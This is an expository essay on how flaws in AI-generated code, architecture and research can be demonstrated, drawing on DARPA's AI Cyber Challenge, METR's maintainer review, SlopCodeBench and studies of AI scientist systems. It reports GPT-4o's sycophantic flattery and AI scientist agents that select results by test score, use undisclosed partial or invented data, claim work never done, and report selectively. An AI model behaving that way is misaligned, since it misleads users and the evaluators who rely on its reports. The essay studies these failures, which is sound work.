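The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, applied the rule on a large scale. Autonomous AI systems competed to find and repair security flaws in real open-source software. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that enables a "harness-reachable crash". A harness is a small program that feeds an input to the software under test. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that crashed the software or triggered a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program and reports forbidden operations.

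*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), by one of the finalist teams, names the sanitizers for C programs, which detect memory errors, use of uninitialized memory, and operations whose result C leaves undefined. A separate tool, Jazzer, did this for Java. The organisers' planted flaws also included ones that let an input escape a permitted directory or make the software run an attacker's commands.

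Automatic proof let the organisers score seven competing systems without trusting any of them. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities in ten projects during the final. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined many different AI agents and search methods, and explains that this works only where something can judge which of their results are correct.

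A generic tool can detect memory errors because they break rules that hold for every program, such as never reading memory outside an array. But whether a user may delete a file depends on the application, and a generic tool doesn't include each application's rules. *Anota* (Wang, Görz et al., 2025) calls violations of such application-specific rules business-logic vulnerabilities. By its count, they make up 27 of the 40 most dangerous types of software weakness on a widely used list.

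*Discovery or Memorization* (2026) gives an example from Graylog, an application for managing computer logs. Users can create access tokens, which let other programs act on their behalf. In a flawed version, a user without special rights could create a token for somebody else. None of the generic sanitizers would detect this, because the application carries out an ordinary request for the wrong person and does not crash. The benchmark therefore uses a check written for this flaw, which raises an alarm only if an unauthorised user receives a working token for a different account. In testing, the check raised an alarm on the flawed version but not on the repaired one.

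Such purpose-built checks are rare. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, found that only two of twelve adaptive testing systems had detectors made for security flaws. The others detected a security flaw only if it caused a visible failure such as a crash. Wang and colleagues therefore let developers write the missing rules into the code, for example that only administrators may run a certain function, and a monitor reports any breach as if it were a crash. With these annotations, an automatic testing tool found 22 previously unknown flaws in Python projects. Demonstrating these flaws depends on the developer having stated the right rule.

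Flaws that crash a program can also go unproven. A planted flaw in systemd, a component of many Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some competing systems ran it only once and discarded a valid proof. Five projects had no harness, so the organisers left them out of the scoring.

In another part of the final, the systems had to judge 13 reports of possible flaws, eight of them genuine. The system from the security company Trail of Bits accepted a report only if it had an input that triggered the flaw. Because of this requirement, it ruled on only one report, correctly. It had no way to reject the five false reports, since failing to trigger a flaw does not show that the flaw is absent. The system from the team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on a language model's judgment, ruled on all 13 and got ten right.

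In the semifinal of DARPA's competition, a system had to prove a flaw itself before its patch, the proposed change to the code, could count. This put systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at triggering them at a disadvantage. In the final, the organisers relaxed the rule and tested each patch against the proofs from all teams. One project, shadowsocks, contained five almost identical memory errors, and three systems repaired some that they had never triggered, so a critic can evidently be right about a flaw that only somebody else can demonstrate.

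A flaw can remain after its demonstration stops working. After the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues had two AI agents repair the planted flaws. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, human experts found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of rounds but left its cause in place. Another fixed an automatically demonstrated crash in an image library but produced wrong colours along edges, for which there was no automatic demonstration.

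### Real bugs that maintainers don't fix

A demonstration rule can also let through true findings that few people care about. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared the bugs that AI agents report with the bugs that maintainers choose to fix. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and found 2,457 bugs in them that were fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then audited the old code, a few files at a time, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also judged which findings matched a bug on the list.

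Recall is the share of maintainer-fixed bugs that an agent found, and precision is the share of its findings that match a maintainer-fixed bug. The best recall was 20.8% and the best precision was 8.1%, from different models. More reasoning effort raised recall, mostly because the agents reported more findings, but hardly changed precision. When an agent audited a whole project in one session, precision was between 17% and 32%, but recall was below 1%.

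Most of the unmatched findings were still real. A panel of models took 100 findings from each of nine audited models and tried to write a proof of concept for each. It confirmed about 85% of the findings it could settle, including 96% of those on the maintainers' list and 84% of the unmatched ones, though the overall rate for three weaker models was only 64% to 73%. As a check, the researchers graded 180 findings by hand without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 that both could settle. At least one side couldn't settle the other 49, so the 85% leaves out a fair number of doubtful cases.

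Maintainers keep fixing old bugs for years, which partly explains a low match rate after 18 months. Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that reported exactly the bugs maintainers will fix within five to ten years would have had a precision of only 26% to 47% at that point. Out of 100 typical findings, about 85 are valid and about 7 match a bug that maintainers fixed within 18 months. By extrapolation, 21 to 27 would match one fixed within ten years.

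The two groups of bugs also differ in kind:

| | Agents' findings | Maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of bug** | | |
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Unhandled degenerate value, such as an empty list | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| No code for a variant of input that the program should support | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 1.1% | 4.5% |
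| **What it takes to make the bug appear** | | |
| Only a specific input | 83.9% | 74.3% |
| A specific environment | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| A person looking at the output | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Agents tend to find small local errors that a single input exposes, which are the easiest to demonstrate. Maintainers more often fix gaps in what the software offers its users. Even within one type of bug, findings from repeated runs of the same model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' list.

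PROBE shows that a bug can be valid and demonstrable without being important. It doesn't show that requiring demonstrations causes this mismatch, because the agents could report bugs in words alone. Such a requirement would still allow most of the bugs maintainers care about, since about three-quarters of their fixes are for bugs that need only a specific input to trigger them.

The results also don't prove that the unfixed bugs are trivial. Maintainers had not seen the agents' reports when they decided what to fix. Paina and colleagues argue that if maintainers had merely lacked time, fixed and unfixed bugs would be of similar types. That is a fair point about time, but maintainers also may not have known about the unfixed bugs. They hear about the bugs that users run into, and a small arithmetic error can do harm unnoticed for years. The list is also imperfect, since the researchers rejected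 12 of the 100 entries they checked manually.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

PROBE infers maintainers' priorities from their past work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers directly in a study published in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which a patch counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's code. The tests had passed 265 of the patches. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests reject good work, which they rarely did.

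The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches came from AI systems. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore expressed the AI systems' results as a percentage of that figure, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches even after allowing for noise.

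Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not properly solve the problem, although it passes the tests.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch solves the problem but damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is, for example, long-winded or ignores the project's conventions.

A critic could often turn the first two kinds of objection into a failing test. Objections to code quality are harder to turn into tests, partly because bad structure may cause trouble only when somebody changes the program later. A rough comparison suggests that tests cannot catch much of what maintainers reject. On the same benchmark, TestJack's search for failing tests refuted only 7.6% of passing patches. TestJack examined a newer model and covered all of the benchmark's projects, so better patches may explain part of the gap,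 but the gap is large.

However, human judgment of these remaining flaws is noisy. Nearly a third of the human patches failed a review that equivalent patches had once passed. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches, since maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Some patches may also have been rejected because standards are higher today. The 68% pass rate comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's adjustment corrects only for good patches that reviewers wrongly reject. If reviewers also accept some bad patches, the real gap is larger than 24 points.

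The study has other limits. The agents could not revise their patches after feedback, as a human programmer normally would, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of better work. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Still, the results count against ignoring every objection that lacks a failing test, because an evaluator who does so will accept many patches that maintainers would not. They also count against deferring to a single reviewer, which will mean rejecting a good deal of acceptable work.

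### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that its standard evaluations looked good, as did A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had measured this. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. The new model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release and later called the decision to launch a mistake.

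The testers reported a flaw but had no evidence to back them up, and OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The A/B tests could not supply that evidence, because they measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A demonstration would not have taken much work. An evaluator could have given the model the same weak business plan many times, presenting it half the time as the user's own and half the time as a rival's, and compared the verdicts. Nobody had built such a test, so a rule that counts only demonstrated flaws would have excluded this one.

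One episode doesn't show how often such unease is justified. This one became known because the release went wrong, while testers' worries about harmless updates seldom become public. OpenAI nonetheless changed its policy and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good.

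## Can a poor architectural choice be shown before its costs arrive?

A program's architecture is how it is divided into parts and how those parts depend on one another. Two programs can give the same output for every input and still have very different architectures. Since a test compares outputs, both programs pass the same tests, and no input can show that one has a worse architecture. A poor architecture makes the program harder to change later, but how much harder depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. Experienced reviewers, such as the maintainers in METR's study, may object to it, but an evaluator who can't judge the design has to rely on their judgment.

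A critic who calls a design poor is making a prediction, which can be written as a sum over possible changes *c*:

```
expected cost of design D  =  cost of building D  +  Σ P(c) × effort(D, c)
```

Design A is worse than design B if future changes to a program built to design A are expected to take more work, with each change weighted by the probability that someone will ask for it. An evaluator can measure the work today by making each change to a copy of the program, but can only forecast the probabilities.

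### From thought experiments to real changes

David Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compares two working designs for a small program. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and sorts the results into an index. One design has a module for each processing step, such as reading, rotating and sorting. In the other, each module hides one decision from the rest, such as how the program stores lines in memory. Parnas listed decisions that were likely to change and asked how many modules each change would affect. A new way of storing lines would mean altering every module of the first design but only one module of the second.

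In 2000 Rick Kazman, Mark Klein and Paul Clements of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described a group version, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM). The people who will use, run and pay for a system propose scenarios, such as "we have to switch to another database within three months", and vote on which matter most. The architects then explain how the design would cope with each. The review produces a list of risks. It gives an evaluator a well-organised expert argument but no demonstration, because nobody makes the changes. For a human team, making them would often cost more than the review could save.

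Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, have made it much easier to carry the changes out. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) sets 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. An agent writes a program for the first specification and then extends its own code as further specifications arrive, without seeing the later specifications or the tests in advance. The specifications define only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and then build on it.

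One of the problems is a tool for searching source code:

| Step | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or text patterns |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Find code by its structure, with placeholders for the parts that vary |
| 4 | Add rules that select code elements, and fix matches automatically |
| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java |

An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its program at step 1 passes that step's tests but, according to Orlanski and colleagues, faces rewrites at steps 2 and 5. If the agent instead puts everything specific to a language behind a common interface, it can add each new language separately. The rewrite at step 2 may be fairly small, because searching for text works the same way in any language. The choice matters more at step 3, when the tool has to find every call to a function whatever its arguments.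 This requires analysing the grammar of the code, which differs between languages. In one solution, the function `find_matches_in_file` had grown to 117 lines by step 5, with branches for every kind of rule inside one loop.

An evaluator can turn the claim "this program is too tied to Python" into a demonstration by giving an agent the step 1 program and the specification for step 2, then recording how much code the agent rewrites, what the work costs and which tests fail. The evaluator can then repeat this with the alternative design and compare the results.

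### What an erosion score can and can't show

Making future changes takes time, so Orlanski and colleagues also score the code directly. Agents often add new logic to functions that are already complicated, and structural erosion measures how far this has gone:

```
mass(f)  =  CC(f) × √SLOC(f)
erosion  =  mass of all functions with CC > 10  /  mass of all functions
```

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decision points plus one. SLOC is the number of lines of source code in the function. Suppose a program has ten small functions with a mass of 12 each and one large function with a complexity of 19 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 190. The program's erosion is 190/310, or about 0.61. If a programmer splits the large function into two functions with a complexity of 10 each, the erosion falls to zero, even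 if the two depend on each other so closely that nobody can change one without changing the other.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 open-source Python projects over time. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the open-source projects. In one extreme case, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92.

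None of the 15 models completed all the steps of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier steps, at 14.8% of steps. Poor architecture isn't the only thing that can lower this rate, because an agent that overlooks an unusual case at step 2 and never repairs it fails every later step, however good the structure is. Even when Orlanski and colleagues ignored the carried-over tests, the best rate was only 28.1%. The average cost of a step also grew 2.2-fold between the start and end of a problem, but later steps may be harder under any design. The benchmark has no second architecture for comparison, so it can't separate the effects of poor architecture from those of missed cases or harder steps.

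The erosion score hardly predicts trouble at the next step. Its correlation was −0.018 with the next step's pass rate and 0.167 with that step's cost. A plain line count predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Instructions to avoid bloated code lowered erosion by 34% to 58% in the three models tested, yet the strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An evaluator can compute erosion in seconds and get the same number every time, but here it is a weak surrogate for later outcomes.

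Scores on this benchmark have changed little with newer models. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a results page from a company that helps fund the work, lists a strict solve rate of 16.33% for GPT-6 Astra, or 32 of the 196 steps, three more than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 14.29% and Claude Fable 5.1 reaches 13.27%. With more reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 wrote less eroded code, and its erosion score fell from 0.70 to 0.50. But it passed the new tests slightly less often, on 27.6% of steps instead of 29.6%.

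### Two experiments that vary the earlier code

A fairer test of inherited code keeps the later task the same and changes only the code it starts from. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed such a test, CodeThread, in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They start with a benchmark task in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in a real project. They empty some of the functions involved, keeping their names and parameters, and have an agent write the missing code. They use the agent's version only if it passes the project's existing tests and doesn't already resolve the issue. The same agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the original human code.

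The agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. The largest drop was 13.1 points, when the success rate of the model GLM 4.7 fell from 45.2% to 32.0% on a benchmark of professional projects. Across all models and benchmarks, there were 454 cases where an agent succeeded from one version of the code and failed from the other, and in 64.3% of them it succeeded from the human version. Each attempt ran only once, so some of these differences are luck, but luck alone should split them about evenly.

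Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predict which version wins. Differences in complexity and length between the two earlier versions did not predict the winner. The clearest predictor in the earlier code was a change in how it handled bad input or errors, which multiplied the odds of the human version winning by 1.83. For example, the human code may stop with an error when an attribute is missing, while the agent's code silently continues with an empty value. However, when a language model examined 262 failures in which the agent's version had diverged from the human one, it attributed only 20.6% to that divergence.

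These error-handling discrepancies are differences in behaviour, not really in architecture. An evaluator could have exposed them on the first day by calling both versions with the missing attribute, but the existing tests didn't include that case. CodeThread also leaves little room for architecture to vary, because the agent fills in an average of 3.5 functions whose names and parameters are fixed.

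*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes, drawn from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent makes all three changes in a row, building on its own work. It also makes the second and third changes starting from the developers' code. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results, each comparing the same change made from the two starting points.

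Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better. But 68% of the later tasks began with code that already failed tests for an earlier change. The agents couldn't see those tests and almost never repaired the errors. Among the 619 tasks where the inherited code passed all earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did slightly better on their own code, passing all the accumulated tests in 57.0% of attempts, against 54.3% from the developers' code. The 95% confidence interval for this 2.7-point advantage runs from −0.5 to +6.1. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used about the same amount of computation.

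So CodeThread finds a cost in agent code that passes its tests, and SWE-Maintain doesn't. The conflict is smaller than it looks. The 2.7-point figure requires all earlier tests to keep passing. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. That range includes several of the smaller drops in CodeThread, though not the largest ones. Several differences between the studies could account for the rest:

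| | Patel and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differs in the earlier code | The bodies of a few functions | Whole changes, in any files |
| Typical later task | On the benchmark with the largest drop, an average of 5.2 files | A median of one file and 17 lines |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Successive changes | Two | Three |

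Task size is the most plausible explanation. A 17-line change to one file rarely has to cross the boundaries between parts of a program, where a poor architecture causes problems. In CodeThread, the average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 points for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. The number of successive changes may also matter. In SWE-Maintain, the overall gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, although inherited errors explain much of that.

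Better models may also leave fewer hidden differences behind. *TensorBench* (2026) measured how often an agent's patch broke tests that had passed before, and the share fell from 27.1% for Claude 4.6 to 16.1% for Claude 4.7. For OpenAI's Codex models, it rose from 28.1% to 36.7%, then fell to 23.6%. No model was tested in both CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, so the effect of newer models can't be separated from that of the experimental design.

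Both experiments may be somewhat unfair to agent code. Many of the tests were written by developers who could see the human version, so a test may depend on that version's conventions. The human code may also have been in the models' training data.

One case in SWE-Maintain shows how a structural weakness can pass tests and still cause failures later. Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model, had to make a library that reads schedules work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The project's developers had defined the missing name once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that used it at the time. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. The project's later code used `xrange` in other places, and when that code was added to the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed because the name was undefined.

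An evaluator could not have run those tests at the time of the first change, because the code that failed didn't exist yet. It is also debatable how bad the agent's choice was. The developers wrote their later code knowing the name was available throughout the file. If they had worked from the agent's version, they would probably have noticed that it wasn't.

Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, and found that none predicted when the change would hinder the next task. The best predictor of a helpful change was whether it had touched the functions that the next task needed to modify, which an evaluator can't know until that task arrives.

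### People and whole projects

All of these later programmers were AI agents. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested whether people find AI-assisted code harder to extend. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Each of the others then received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code didn't differ significantly from those who received code written without AI, either in how long they took or in the quality of the resulting code.

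Random assignment makes this good evidence about its own setting, but the experiment covered only one application and one round of further work, so problems that build up over dozens of changes would not have appeared. It also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Developers using assistants then still made most of the structural decisions, so the result provides little evidence about architecture that an agent chose by itself.

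Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, looked for structural damage in 74 open-source Java projects that had started using coding agents, and compared them with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of doing so. They took monthly snapshots of each project from six months before adoption to six months after, and estimated the effect of adoption by comparing how much the two groups changed. An automatic tool counted architectural smells, which are suspicious patterns in the dependencies between parts of a program, such as a cycle in which package A depends on B, B on C, and C on A.

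The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% after adoption because the amount of code grew by 12.8% while the number of smells barely changed (+1.1%, well within chance). Larsen and Moghaddam also cite an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, in which complexity rose by 41% and warnings from automatic code checkers by 30%. Agents may therefore make individual functions messier without tangling the connections between packages, at least at first.

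Six months is a short time for an architecture to decay, and cycles make up most of the total, so the total could hide an increase in rarer smells. Confirming a smell also doesn't prove that it will cause harm. For example, an evaluator can confirm a cycle in minutes by following the dependencies from a component back to itself, but that doesn't prove the cycle will make any future change harder.

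### Comparing two designs

The most direct evidence that one design is better than another comes from building both and making the same changes to each. Sagenschneider (2026) did this in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* for one function of a veterinary clinic's web application. One version used Spring, a common Java framework, and agents added each new business rule to an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, a framework in which each rule is a separate function and a configuration file connects the functions. Agents implemented the same sixty rules in both versions, ten times under each of five sets of instructions, for a total of 6,000 implementations.

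Total complexity was similar everywhere, varying by 7% to 20% depending on the measure. The main difference was whether it was concentrated in a few places or spread out. The more concentrated code did better on comprehension, cost and time. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, whose design spreads rules out, so the author would probably have preferred the opposite result. The finding also raises a doubt about erosion scores, which treat concentration as damage. An agent may work faster when everything relevant is in one place, but a team of people might prefer small separate pieces. The effort in the formula therefore depends on who will maintain the program as well as on its design.

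Such a comparison is now affordable for a small program. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $1.51 per step in SlopCodeBench, so ten attempts at a change on each of two designs would cost about $30. But ten attempts can reveal only a very large difference, and showing a small one costs far more. By the usual statistical rules, reliably telling a 50% success rate from a 45% one takes roughly 1,600 attempts on each design, or close to $5,000 in total at the same price.

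The alternative design must also exist. An agent can write a second version of the code-search tool in minutes, but nobody will rebuild a bank's payment system just to test a reviewer's criticism. A critic could rebuild one part and make the changes there, but the evaluator would then have to assume that the part is representative. That is doubtful because the worst architectural problems often lie in the connections between parts. Libraries are easier to test because other programs start to depend on their design immediately. Snorkel AI lists a benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, that measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use, and the best pass rate on it is 48.9%.

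Almost any design handles some change badly, so a critic who reads the code before choosing the test changes can make good work look poor. An author who knows the changes in advance can prepare for only those and neglect the rest, deliberately or not. Sagenschneider therefore fixed the sixty rules before the experiment began, and Orlanski and colleagues hide later specifications from the agents. An evaluator can also draw up the list of changes without the critic or the author, perhaps from the history of comparable projects.

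These precautions make the list fairer, but it can still be wrong. Sometimes the current specification hints at later requirements. At step 1 of the code-search problem, every search rule has an optional list of languages, but only Python is allowed in it. There would be little reason for such a list unless more languages would be added later. But nothing in that specification suggests that the tool will later have to repair the code it finds.

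A critic can sometimes make a convincing case against a design without knowing exact probabilities. Suppose a common interface for languages takes two extra hours to write now and would save six hours when the first new language is added. It is worth building if the chance of a new language is more than one in three. An evaluator who knows the product but not programming can have a sensible opinion on whether the chance is that high. If one design takes no longer to build than another and is at least as easy to change in every listed case, the probabilities of those changes don't matter.

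A critic can therefore demonstrate that adding JavaScript takes more work in one program than in another, with little effort for a small program and a lot for a large system. To demonstrate that an architecture is poor, the critic also has to assume which changes will come and who will make them. If the critic can neither name a change that would be hard nor produce a better design, the claim can't be demonstrated yet. It may still be true. An experienced engineer might have distrusted the agent's piecemeal replacement of `xrange` on sight, two changes before any test failed.

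## When does a statistical flaw need a costly experiment to expose it?

Unlike a critic of an architecture, a critic of a statistical result often doesn't have to predict future changes, because the evidence of the flaw may already be in the reported numbers, the raw data or the records of the work. If it isn't, somebody has to collect new data.

| What exposes the flaw | Example | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
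| Recomputing from the reported numbers | An average that no set of whole-number answers could produce | Seconds |
| Reanalysing the raw data | A program treated 999, the code for "age unknown", as an age | Minutes to hours, and a few dollars if an AI agent does the work |
| Reading the full log of runs | An agent tried 20 analyses and reported only the best | About half an hour for an AI judge, if a log exists |
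| Collecting new data | An effect appeared by chance in a small sample | From hours of computing to years of laboratory work |

### Checking the numbers and the data

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two older tools that need only the published paper. The GRIM test looks for impossible averages. If 20 people each answer with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is wrong. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the other reported figures. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. When Statcheck's developers applied it to roughly a quarter of a million p-values, they found at least one mismatch in about half the papers. A mismatch proves that a number is wrong, but it may be only a typing error that doesn't affect the conclusion.

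Reanalysis used to take a specialist days, but AI agents can now do much of it cheaply. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code got 93.4% of them right. People had already reproduced nearly all of these results, so the figure measures the agent's skill, not the reliability of social science. In ten tasks, essential data or code was missing, and the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code always recognised this when it had not seen the paper, but only 63.3% of the time when it had, because it tended to copy the published number instead. Evaluators who ask an agent to recheck a result should therefore withhold that result from it.

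Rerunning faulty code on the same data reproduces the fault. To expose the 999 error in the table, someone has to look at the ages, remove the false ones and show that the result changes.

### Four failures that a finished paper can hide

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looks for four flaws in the work of two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Such systems carry out a research project from the first idea to the finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that a paper by The AI Scientist scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

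Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have appeared in the systems' training data. The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". The researchers then built a separate experiment for each flaw.

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers asked each one to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed in random order under meaningless names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels until the researchers also showed it the best previous score on each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest group then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

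Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a program during training. Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that it had seen the labels. They found no such leakage, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. Its code showed that it had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, which its papers sometimes failed to mention. A reader could tell from the impossible scores that something was wrong, but would need the code to find the cause.

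To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test data that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently reported only the higher one, as a dishonest system would. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure whenever the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

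The clearest failure was choosing among finished results by their test scores. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between versions of a program and save the test data for one final measurement, because choosing by test score makes the winner look better than it is. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate projects to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest candidate before the swap but chose it 49.0% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1.0% to 10.0%.

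Finally, they asked a language model to detect the four flaws in sets of 200 projects, half of them flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

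Even with the logs and code, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. It was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably read the logs better, but no model can recover information that a paper omits. The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, so accuracy on natural cases may differ.

The detector's verdict is still only an allegation, but an evaluator can demonstrate the flaw by counting the runs in the log and comparing them with what the paper reports. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless drugs, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the paper mentions only the successful test, an evaluator can find the other 19 in the log within minutes, but might need a new trial to expose the fluke if no log was kept.

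### Selective reporting in 2026

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) shows how quickly an AI judge can check papers against good records. Nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with its code and logs. Writing the 135 papers took 1,943 hours. Grading them took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper. The judge failed 114 papers. It found conflicts between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and claims of work that the agent never did in 68. In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development.

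These rates depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many. They also checked 256 numbers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files but referred to something else. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra operations on a quantum computer, but in the files 1.57 was a time in seconds, so a simple search for the number would have missed the error.

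The evidence is mixed on whether agents deliberately pick flattering results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and disclosed this barely or not at all. When the researcher removed the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviews all the model calls and code behind two papers and reports that the agents instead gave up attractive early claims in favour of negative results.

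Selection can also produce flawed papers that look sound. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing opinions on questions such as whether coffee is healthy, then had them analyse the same data. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides tended to reach different conclusions, yet 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. In the logs, the two sides' results were almost the same in the first round, diverged in later rounds and differed even more once the agents chose what to report.

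An agent that leaves failed runs out of its paper could also leave them out of its log. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, therefore argues that research tools should automatically record prompts, outputs and decisions during the work. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, gives less protection than it used to, since an agent can quickly try out many plans in private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes this criticism of research that uses language models for its analyses. It proposes preregistering the analysis for the next model to be released, and nobody can try out a plan on a model that doesn't exist yet.

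### Replaying the agent

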